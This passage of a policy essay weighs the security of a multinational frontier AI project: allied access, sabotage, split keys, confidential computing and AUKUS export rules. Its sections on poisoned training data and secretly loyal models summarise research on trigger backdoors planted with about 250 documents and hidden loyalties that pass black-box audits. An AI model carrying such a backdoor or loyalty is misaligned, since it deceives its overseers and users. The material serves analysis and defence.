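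Allies also began cooperating without the United States before the order. In April, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) named France, Germany and Canada as Britain's partners. In May, Britain signed an AI security agreement with Australia (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, 2026). By then Australia had opened its own AI security centre, according to The Star.

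After the September dispute, Narayan argued that Britain needed to develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He announced a task force to protect government systems and said two pilot schemes using frontier AI had already found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in those systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access by helping British firms test AI for critical services and researching ways to verify international agreements, but none of these measures would give Britain its own frontier model.

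Australia may become more closely tied to American companies. Anthropic is considering training Claude there, and Wroe thinks building in trusted countries would spread risk. Doing so would also put copies of the weights under foreign law.

### Using a model and joining a project

These events provide no estimate of how often allies leak, because allies could only query the models. Anthropic could end that access within hours by changing settings on its own servers, but a government can't take back what an ally's scientists have learned from secret research. Governments therefore have good reason to be slower to admit allies to a project than to sell them a product.

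In June the United States cut allies off with immediate effect, and in October it restored early testing after British lobbying. Neither decision needed a vote or a treaty change. This makes Forethought's proposal for binding allied vetoes more attractive to allies but less credible, since an American government that objected to a veto might look for a way round it. The proposal's physical safeguards, such as split keys, would be worth more to the allies than a written promise.

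The episode also showed that a joint project would need a standing exemption from export controls for allied staff before work began. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a British or Japanese colleague as an export to that colleague's country, even when both people are in the same room. Without the exemption, one official could send another letter and stop the allied staff from working.

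## Who could sabotage a joint project, and who would want to

A saboteur wants a joint project to fail, run late or serve someone else, whereas a thief wants it to keep producing things worth stealing. An ally that would never sell the model's weights to a rival might still want the power to stop anyone from using them. The lead government could also disrupt the project. If it sent an export-control letter that stopped allied staff from working, the letter would hold up the project as effectively as a fire in its data centre. Defences against spies wouldn't catch this, because the government would be acting openly.

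A second act of sabotage also causes a second delay, whereas a second thief who takes the same weights adds little damage. But the project can often restore sabotaged work from a backup, and it can't undo a theft.

### Tampered equipment

Stuxnet probably reached Iran's centrifuges through contractors and portable drives, and the suppliers of an AI project's chips, cooling and software would have similar opportunities. They may find it easier to delay the project than to end it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet seems to have damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the essay's small sample of war games, covert sabotage slowed the American and Chinese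 projects but never halted either.

A delay could still decide a close race. The security chief whom Harris and Harris quote thought that replacing one key data-centre component would take at least six months. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the American analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. One well-placed supplier might therefore cause a delay as long as the whole lead.

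Using several suppliers gives an attacker more ways in, but it also limits how far one flaw can spread. If every site used the same cooling controller, one tampered update could stop them all. A project with different equipment at each allied site would probably have more small failures but fewer that stop the whole project.

### Poisoned training data

A partner could also damage a model through the text it supplies for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

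The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the largest on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text, and trained every version three times, for 72 models in all.

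One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text, the share used in one earlier study, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of doctored examples, even when the amount of clean data rose a hundredfold. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

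Nobody has shown that 250 documents could corrupt a frontier model. The largest model in the study was much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's answers from English to German. Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". More complicated sabotage might need many more documents.

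The study still matters for the choice of partners. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, a partner that supplies a thousandth of the data could do as much harm as one that supplies half. The government would have to check small contributors as carefully as large ones, including the outside contractors who often write fine-tuning data. The defender's one advantage is that the attacker has to act first, so the project can search its data and test the finished model afterwards. It could also record who supplied each document, but those records wouldn't help much if the project started from a company's existing model, which could have been poisoned before the government's rules applied.

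### A model loyal to one party

A saboteur might want the project to succeed and then serve his own interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and these pass black-box audits, where testers can only question the model and read its answers. The paper cites a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a much milder case than a loyalty designed to stay hidden, since outsiders noticed the behaviour.

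Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did most of the research could pass its loyalty on to its successors. The note covers attacks by foreign hackers, company insiders, and an AI system that has developed its own goals and tampers with the next model.

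In a joint project, the lead government and its main contractor would be better placed than any ally to plant a secret loyalty in the model. Forethought's draft treaty lets members set limits on the model's values, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person, but a secret loyalty would break that rule without a vote.

Allies would help find hidden loyalties in the AI, because each would have a strong reason to look for any that favoured someone else. A purely American project would have fewer people with that motive. However, if black-box audits can miss a hidden loyalty, allied inspectors would need to examine the training data and perhaps the weights, which the lead government most wants to keep from them. It would refuse if it worried mainly about theft, but might accept the extra exposure if it worried as much about a coup by its own officials.

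### Partners and staff who want to stop

A partner can halt work by leaving, and the effect depends on what it withdraws. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, the project's existing chips would keep running, and the shortage would come later, when the project needed more. If a host country closed a data centre, the project would lose that computing power the same day.

If the eight allies hosted equal shares of the half of the project's computing power that Forethought would place abroad, each would have 6.25% of the total, and losing one host would make a training run about 7% longer. Putting the foreign half in only the two best-protected countries would make theft harder and leave fewer sites to guard, but losing one host would then make the run a third longer.

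A partner could withdraw without hostile intent. A court might order a halt, or a new government might have promised voters to leave. An ally could object to a new use of a model trained on its secrets, and the holders of split keys could refuse to unlock the weights.

Staff may also want to stop the project for reasons of conscience. Theodore Hall spied at Los Alamos partly for such reasons, and some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted to stop training new models. Someone who believed that the next training run could kill millions of people might feel justified in damaging it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let technical staff halt a run would give such a person a lawful alternative. It would probably prevent more sabotage of this kind than it enabled, if managers took the halts seriously.

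### Kill switches as a weapon

Forethought would give all nine founders kill switches, which would protect the allies from an American seizure of the project. But a founder could also use its switch to extract concessions, and a thief could use a stolen one to stop everyone's work.

Suppose that each of the nine switches had a 2% chance each year of someone stealing or misusing it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6%. If two holders had to act together, a wrongful shutdown would require at least two such failures in the same year, which has a chance of about 1.3%. The 1.3% figure would be higher if all the switches came from one manufacturer, since a thief who defeated one could probably defeat the others.

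A two-holder rule gives each ally less protection, because one that discovered a betrayal would have to convince another before acting. This seems acceptable, since an American seizure would threaten all eight allies. The main danger is delay, because troops could take over a building before two prime ministers had agreed to act.

The effect of the switch matters as much as the number of people who hold one. At a 16.6% yearly risk, the project would lose an average of almost nine weeks a year if the switches destroyed a year's work, but little more than a day if they paused it for a week. The United States could probably undo a pause at a site on its own soil, though, so a switch that did little harm if stolen would also give allies little protection. Under Forethought's milder version, a thief could affect only one founder's chips.

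A rival might also prefer stealing an off switch to bombing a data centre, because it could then stop the project without killing anyone or revealing who had used the switch.

### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of sabotage by rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. Eric Schmidt also co-wrote the proposal for a defensive coalition. They expect that if a state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that this threat should deter each side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

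Under MAIM, states threaten to strike a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. The sabotage would begin quietly, with insiders tampering with training data, weights or chip factories. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people.

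Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. A project built to SL5, like the one Harris and Harris want, could look like such an escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours putting data centres far from cities, so that a strike would not kill civilians.

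*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This conflicts with ordinary security advice, because a partner that improved the project's defences would make covert sabotage harder but, on this argument, an open attack more tempting.

Many strategists doubt that rivals would attack openly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's early response to the theory, and Mazarr repeats its main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before it was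 attacked could then prevent the attack. Mazarr says the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MIRI's essay adds that progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a state that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. For example, no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said precisely how it would respond. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to react. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create.

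This last reply is fair, but it supports MAIM's prediction of sabotage better than its claim that deterrence would be stable. Quiet sabotage takes few resources and is easy to deny, so a state can try it without an agreed threshold or a credible missile threat. The planners of a joint project should expect it even if they think MAIM would fail as a deterrent.

### Seeing a rival's progress

For threats of sabotage to keep the peace, each side must see what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which thinks that such a standoff may arise by default. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why states may see too little:

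- Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but new training methods may matter just as much.
- A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites.
- Spying to measure progress looks much like spying to steal it, so each side will hide more.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said had cost much less than American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

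A state might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might notice a real breakthrough too late. A state that fears the second mistake more will attack on weaker evidence. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help, but MIRI argues in an essay that their reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to get rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

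Giving rivals some access to the project could make them less likely to misjudge what it is doing. If China had a seat on the board, as Forethought's draft treaty might allow, it could learn that a new data centre was for medical research, or that a training run had paused. But it would also learn where the project was weakest. An outside inspectorate that confirmed only a few facts, such as the size of a training run, would provide much of the same reassurance while revealing less.

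### Which states would hold back

Mueller, one of the RAND critics, names three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A government can make an attack unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. The three can be put into one rule. A rival has reason to sabotage the project if

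p × s × D > a × (R + B)

p is the chance that the project will succeed, D is the harm the rival expects from its success, and s is the share of that danger that sabotage would remove. On the other side, a is the chance that others identify the saboteur, R is the harm the rival would suffer from retaliation, and B is the value of the benefits the rival would lose. The table uses invented numbers, including 50% for a and 16 for R.

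| Project | p | s | D | B | Gain from sabotage | Expected cost | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American only, no benefits for the rival | 40% | 25% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Sabotage |
| American only, with benefits | 40% | 25% | 100 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Hold back |
| Wider coalition, more likely to succeed | 60% | 25% | 100 | 8 | 15 | 12 | Sabotage |
| Wider coalition, with vetoes the rival trusts | 60% | 25% | 70 | 8 | 10.5 | 12 | Hold back |
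| Wider coalition, harder to sabotage | 60% | 15% | 100 | 8 | 9 | 12 | Hold back |

Offering a rival benefits can persuade it not to sabotage the project, but a coalition that makes the project more likely to succeed can make sabotage worthwhile again. Benefits also do less to prevent covert sabotage, because the saboteur loses them only if others can prove what it did. If the chance of proof fell from 50% to 25%, the rival's expected loss from sabotage would be 6, and it would sabotage the project in all five cases.

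Membership would probably make the most difference to allied chip suppliers, which could do serious harm. Forethought suggests that if they built a rival project, they could even threaten to sell its weights to China. Shares alone might not satisfy them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely worried if one state started an intelligence recursion, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. Giving them a vote on whether to start one would address that fear.

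China has the strongest means of sabotage, and ordinary membership would do little to protect China's interests. Under Forethought's plan, the nine founders could pass any decision over China's objection, however many of the available shares it bought. China would receive money and information but still face an AGI controlled by the United States and its allies. For now its motive may be weak. According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and see no moment of strategic defeat approaching. That could change quickly if the United States announced a secret project to win.

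Russia has less to gain from waiting. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that presents the MAIM theory, says Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting its rivals. They also doubt that Russia would believe an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Under Forethought's formula for countries in good standing, Russia's share of the equity would be about 0.1%, which is unlikely to outweigh its fear of American superintelligence.

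James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks the fear is exaggerated. He argues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons. If Russian and Chinese leaders agreed, they would have much less reason to attack. But Mueller argues that their beliefs matter as much as the facts, and a classified project would give them little evidence to correct those beliefs.

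Countries with no frontier projects of their own would be the easiest to satisfy, because they would give up nothing by promising not to train frontier models and could gain a great deal from cheap access to the best ones. But few of them could sabotage the project anyway, so giving them these benefits would improve its security the least.

### How a wider coalition looks from outside

An excluded rival such as China might fear a project run by nine governments more than one run by the United States alone. The coalition would have more money and chips, and because the United States would hold most of the votes, China might think the other eight governments were helping an American bid for dominance. Allied vetoes would reassure it only if it thought Japan or Britain would use them to protect China.

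A coalition would also be more dangerous to attack openly. Bombing a data centre in Germany or Japan could start a war with a treaty ally of the United States as well as with the United States itself. Having sites in several countries would also make the project harder to destroy in a single attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach, which aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient. Mazarr also recommends dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. However, each additional site would give a covert saboteur more guards to try to bribe.

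Taiwan is the hardest case, because China could cut off the project's chips by blockading the island, without striking the United States. Forethought's list of founders omits Taiwan, which might make a blockade a little less likely, but moving chip production elsewhere would do more to protect the project.

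## Can partners take part without holding the secrets?

Partners can contribute to a classified project without holding its secrets, and they can't leak secrets they never had. Germany could pay for part of the project, and the Netherlands could equip its chip factories, without either government seeing the training code. The lead government can also let partners use a model, test it or hold part of the key that unlocks it, while keeping the weights and methods to itself. These arrangements are safer than full membership, but a partner with something valuable to offer may not accept them.

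### Six grades of participation

The table starts with the arrangement that gives a partner the least to leak. The last column is guesswork because no government has publicly made such an offer.

| Form | What the partner could leak | What it gains | Would it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | Budgets and timetables | A share of the profits | Companies and small states probably would |
| Restricted use | The model's answers | The model's help, until someone cuts it off | Most would, if they could get nothing better |
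| Testing on the lead's premises | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Early warning of dangers | Britain probably would |
| Hosting a data centre | The weights, if the protective hardware fails | Physical control over part of the project | Allies that fear an American takeover would want it |
| One compartment of research | The methods used there | Know-how that its scientists keep | Countries with strong laboratories would |
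| Full access | Everything | A model it could run alone | Any ally would, but the lead government might refuse |

Even a partner that only invests would learn something about the project's timing. If the project had to raise $1 trillion for one training run, the payment schedule would show roughly when the run was due to start. Investors may also want benefits besides profit. Forethought's draft treaty would let member countries buy the most advanced AI chips. This would reveal none of the project's methods, but it would help a member train its own model if it later left.

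Restricted use keeps the weights on the lead government's servers. *SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private use of AI models, treats hiding weights from users as a solved problem when the provider hosts the model remotely, but it leaves out attacks in which a user works out the model's parameters from many answers. A classified project would need to defend against these attacks by limiting each user's questions, which also slows distillation.

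Testers working on the lead government's premises would see more dangerous behaviour than ordinary users do, but their notes could stay there. This arrangement would suit Britain, whose early access to American models proved fragile in 2026. However, a lead government with something to hide could give visiting testers a less dangerous model than the one it used.

Hosting is the hardest form of participation to rank by risk. A host whose equipment keeps the weights unreadable might have less to leak than a visiting tester. But if the equipment failed, the host could copy the finished model, which would do more immediate damage than the leak of one research method.

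A partner can use a technology without full knowledge of it, as with the nuclear submarines Australia is due to build under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. The three governments plan to supply the reactors as complete, welded units that never need refuelling, so Australia can run them without learning to make the fuel. But breaking open a reactor takes heavy equipment and leaves obvious damage, while a file can be copied without either.

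### Splitting a key nine ways

Forethought's proposal to split the key to the weights among nine founders would work roughly like this:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a random secret number, the key. The encrypted file is useless without it.
2. The computer picks a random curve that starts at a height equal to the key.
3. It gives each founder one point on the curve, called a share, and erases the key and the curve.
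4. When six founders agree to unlock the weights, they combine their points, work out the curve and read the key from its starting height.

A version that needs only two holders uses a straight line. Suppose the line starts at 7, which is the key, and rises by 3 at each step. The three holders' points are then 10, 13 and 16. Together, the holders of 10 and 13 can see that the line rises by 3 and work back to 7. Someone who knows only the 10 can't, because a line through that point could start at any height.

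Needing six holders takes a more complicated curve:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

K is the key and the other five letters are random numbers. Six points are enough to solve for the six unknowns, but five leave every possible key equally likely. Real systems get this exact secrecy by using only the remainders after division by a large prime number. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

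Suppose a spy has a 10% chance each year of stealing any given founder's share, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of the spy getting exactly six shares in a given year is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, because there are 84 ways to choose six founders from nine. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine shares gives about 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

The founders could also lose the use of their own model. If four shares go missing, or their holders refuse to use them, only five remain. With a 10% chance for each share, the chance of that is about 0.8%. Other thresholds give different risks:

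| Shares needed | Chance of theft | Chance of being locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Under 0.0001% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | Under 0.0001% | 61% |

A thief with several years to collect shares is much more likely to succeed. If the shares stayed the same for five years, each would have a 41% chance of being stolen in that time, and the chance of a thief holding six would be about 11%. The founders could reduce the five-year risk to about 0.03% by making a new set of shares every year, because old shares don't work with new ones. They can do this without putting the key back together.

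As with the kill switches, a flaw common to all the shares would raise the risk. If all nine founders kept their shares in the same type of device, and there was a 1% chance each year that a spy would find a flaw that opened all of them, theft would be more than 150 times as likely as it would be without that chance.

### What a split key can't do

Weights have to be readable wherever the model runs, so a thief can attack the machines running it instead of the founders. A split key therefore protects backups, copies in transit and models that nobody is using. It does little for a model in constant use, or for one still in training, since the people training it need to inspect it.

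Any six founders could also use the key without US agreement. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Under Forethought's voting rules, such a group could never pass a major decision. But half of the project's computing power would be on allied territory, so six allies could have both the key and the machines to run the model.

The project could fix this by locking the weights twice, with one key for the United States and another split among the eight allies so that any five could use it together. That would match the voting rule and keep the chance of theft at about 0.004%. But the chance of being locked out would rise to 10.5%, mostly because losing the American key alone would lock everyone out. The United States could keep spare copies, but thieves could steal those too.

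The allies want the key partly as a safeguard against an American takeover, but that safeguard works only if nobody kept an unencrypted copy. No mathematical method can prove that a copy doesn't exist, so the allies would need inspectors at the training site from the beginning.

A key also does not protect what researchers know. Fuchs could have described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contacts even if every document at Los Alamos had needed six signatures to open. A researcher could likewise reveal a training method that fits in a few sentences.

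### Hardware that hides the model from its host

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The chip decrypts the model's weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the computer can't read. It can also send a signed statement of what code it is running, which is called attestation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends confidential computing for weights and training code.

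Attestation combined with a split key could let an ally host a model it can't read. A chip in Japan would prove that it was running the approved code, and six founders would check the proof before releasing the key to that chip alone. Visiting testers could also use attestation to confirm that their model was the same one the project used elsewhere, but it wouldn't show whether that model had a hidden loyalty.

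The hardware has improved quickly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip with this protection in wide use. It encrypted data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip, but not the AI chip's own memory or the direct links between several H100s. The unencrypted links were a serious gap for frontier models, which are too big for one chip. Nvidia designed its next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt both the memory and the links, but no cloud company was yet offering the B100, a Blackwell chip, with this protection turned on.

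*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the weights now stay encrypted in the chip's memory and on the links, and that the operator can neither read nor alter the work. With some software changes, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown on earlier chips at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

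But researchers disagree about what Blackwell protects. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are stored unencrypted in the chip's memory, because encrypting it would make the chip far too slow, and access rules control which programs can read them. Those rules should stop a hacker working over a network, but a host government that can take the chip to a laboratory might be able to read the weights from memory directly. The lead government would therefore have to test the chips itself before sending weights abroad.

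The survey also notes that designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks to gain speed. The technology therefore protects a model better from hackers, cloud staff and other customers than from a host state whose engineers can open the machines. A project would take a risk by relying on this hardware in a country whose intelligence service it didn't trust.

The founders would also have to trust Nvidia, because anyone who obtained the keys its chips use to sign attestations could fake one. Users could still distil the model from its answers, and the host could still switch off the power.

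### AUKUS and its licence-free trade

Hardware doesn't solve the legal problem of letting allied staff see controlled technology. AUKUS is the most developed attempt to solve it. Besides submarines, the pact covers joint work on other military technology, including AI, under its Pillar Two. Normally an American company needs a State Department licence to send a controlled part or drawing abroad, even to a close ally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), Congress agreed to waive this requirement for Australia and Britain if their own export controls were good enough. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that they were, and the exemption began that September.

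The final version of the exemption is in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). British and Australian companies have to pass vetting and join a list of authorised users, while American companies only have to register. The exemption covers classified material, but an item generally can't go on to a fourth country without American permission. Technologies on an excluded list still need licences or some other approval.

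By the end of 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined. Industry representatives gave slightly different numbers in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), about 600 Australian users and 250 British ones. They said some British applications had taken four to six months, but the wait had since fallen to about a month. An executive at Babcock, a large defence contractor, said the system was working well and saved some time. Smaller firms may have found it harder. A month earlier, committee member Fred Thomas had told colleagues that companies were saying "we still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025).

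Many companies seem to have kept applying for licences out of habit. American officials checked three months of requests for Britain and Australia and found that the excluded list ruled out the exemption for only about 18% of them. Some of the rest probably involved companies that weren't authorised users, but others may have been unnecessary. In August 2026 the two governments were still urging companies to use the exemptions instead of defaulting to licences (Australian Department of Defence, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment*, 2026).

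The exemption has given partners some new access. In November 2025 nearly 30 Australian companies viewed American submarine data directly for the first time, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *Australian industry gains unprecedented access to US submarine technical data* (2025). They saw component specifications in a secure setting. The exemption does not cover reactors, and the president of Rolls-Royce Submarines told the committee that governments share that technology under a separate treaty.

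An AI project could copy this division, with a general exemption for ordinary parts and software and a narrower treaty for weights and training methods. It would have to set the boundary carefully, because American officials took an average of 16.6 days to process requests for excluded items. That delay is tolerable for a radar component, but not for researchers who exchange code several times a day.

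An exemption is also easier to withdraw than a treaty. The State Department narrowed Canada's older exemption in 1999 after unauthorised exports and re-exports, and widened it again in 2001 once Canada had improved its controls. Narrowing an exemption is a reasonable way to discipline a partner for mishandling aircraft parts, but it wouldn't recover a training method. The AUKUS countries could also lose access through a sudden order, as they did in June 2026, when Lutnick cut off their access to Anthropic's models even though the United States had already relaxed some licence rules for them.

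Easier trade hasn't yet produced much new equipment. A technology industry representative told the British committee in October 2025 that Pillar Two had run only two innovation challenges, and another witness said it had no dedicated money. The committee concluded in April 2026 that progress was inadequate, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026).

The three governments announced their first major Pillar Two project on 30 May 2026 (National Law Review, *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project*, 2026). It will develop equipment for underwater drones and should deliver its first results from 2027. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces First Pillar II Signature Project* says four suppliers will share £3 million and the governments promised to shorten the excluded list. In December, Bryce Barros still warned in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that the partners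 risked running experiments without giving their forces anything to use.

Money and unclear goals probably explain these delays more than licences do. AUKUS therefore shows that close allies can agree on legal access to one another's technology within a few years, but the partners in an AI project would first need to decide what they were building.

### Whose clearance counts

Permission to send a document abroad is of little use if nobody there is cleared to read it. American rules have a narrow exception that lets a foreign citizen with rare skills see some information, up to the Secret level, for a particular contract, if the government could release that information to the person's own country. A Chinese researcher would not qualify, however trustworthy, because the government could not release the information to China. The most valuable weights and methods would probably be classified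 above Secret, so the exception would not cover them.

The AUKUS rule for classified equipment is more flexible. It allows access for British or Australian citizens with a second nationality if they hold a clearance at Secret level or above from any of the three governments. An AI project could use the same approach for foreign-born researchers who have become citizens of a member state.

Mutual recognition of clearances would go further, letting people cleared by one government work on another's secrets without a second investigation. AUKUS hasn't achieved this. Its members classify documents and clear people differently, and Babcock's executive expected this to become a bigger problem as more staff moved between countries. Mott MacDonald, an engineering firm, told the committee that experts could lose their British clearance while supporting an AUKUS partner, then have to reapply when they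 returned and be unable to do their normal work while they waited.

British and Australian ministers agreed in February 2026 to speed up work on clearances, according to the UK government's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026). In April a parliamentary committee asked for a plan within six months. Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) records that when an MP asked about progress, the minister listed none in a June answer and deferred to the government's formal reply, which followed in July. Sophia Gaston, a foreign policy analyst, told a UK Parliament committee that politics would be both the biggest obstacle to closer cooperation and the biggest help.

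A faster clearance system would still need to guard against another spy like Klaus Fuchs. The agreement could let the receiving government read each person's file and refuse individuals without having to repeat each investigation.

### General Groves and the open seminar

Once partners have joined a project, compartments are the main way to limit what each one learns. People have argued about the drawbacks of compartments since the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it, wanted people to know everything their own job required and nothing else. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, supported putting the bomb's designers in one isolated laboratory partly so that they could talk freely.

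Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about progress and problems across the laboratory. Groves thought it was a security risk. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought a physicist in one group might solve another group's problem, and that people worked better if they understood the purpose of their work. The colloquium continued, but Groves kept tight limits on what Los Alamos could exchange with the project's other sites, and the army censored the scientists' mail and restricted their travel.

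The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later described two cases in which secrecy did harm. In one, young soldiers were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Feynman said they became so enthusiastic that they invented better methods and worked at night.

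The other case was about safety at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Staff there knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos saw them handling uranium solutions in ways that would become dangerous as the uranium became more enriched. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

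Both stories are Feynman's own recollections, and he was a good storyteller, so the ninefold figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement. He also favored openness. Groves could reply that the seminar let a spy like Fuchs hear about work outside his own group. But Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, so he would probably have known its most important secrets even under stricter compartmentalization.

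### The same rules in an AI laboratory

Some AI work is easy to divide into compartments. The people who design cooling systems don't need to know how the model learns, and a chip team can work from a list of requirements. Training is harder to split, because a change in the data can affect how the model responds to safety training months later. If separate compartments handled data and safety training, each might spend weeks looking for a fault that the other could quickly explain.

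An invented example shows when this delay is worth accepting. Suppose a project is two years ahead of its rival, and compartments slow its research by a quarter, which would set it back about six months over two years. Suppose also that without compartments it had a 40% chance of losing all its methods to the rival, and with them the whole lead, for an expected loss of 9.6 months. If compartments meant that a thief got only a quarter of the methods, the expected loss would fall to 2.4 months. The compartments would then save 7.2 months, slightly more than the six they took, so they would be worth having.

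The rules wouldn't be worth it if they slowed research by a third, because the project would lose eight months. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown for AI research, so a government could easily get this choice wrong. It could reduce the uncertainty by trying the rules on one team first.

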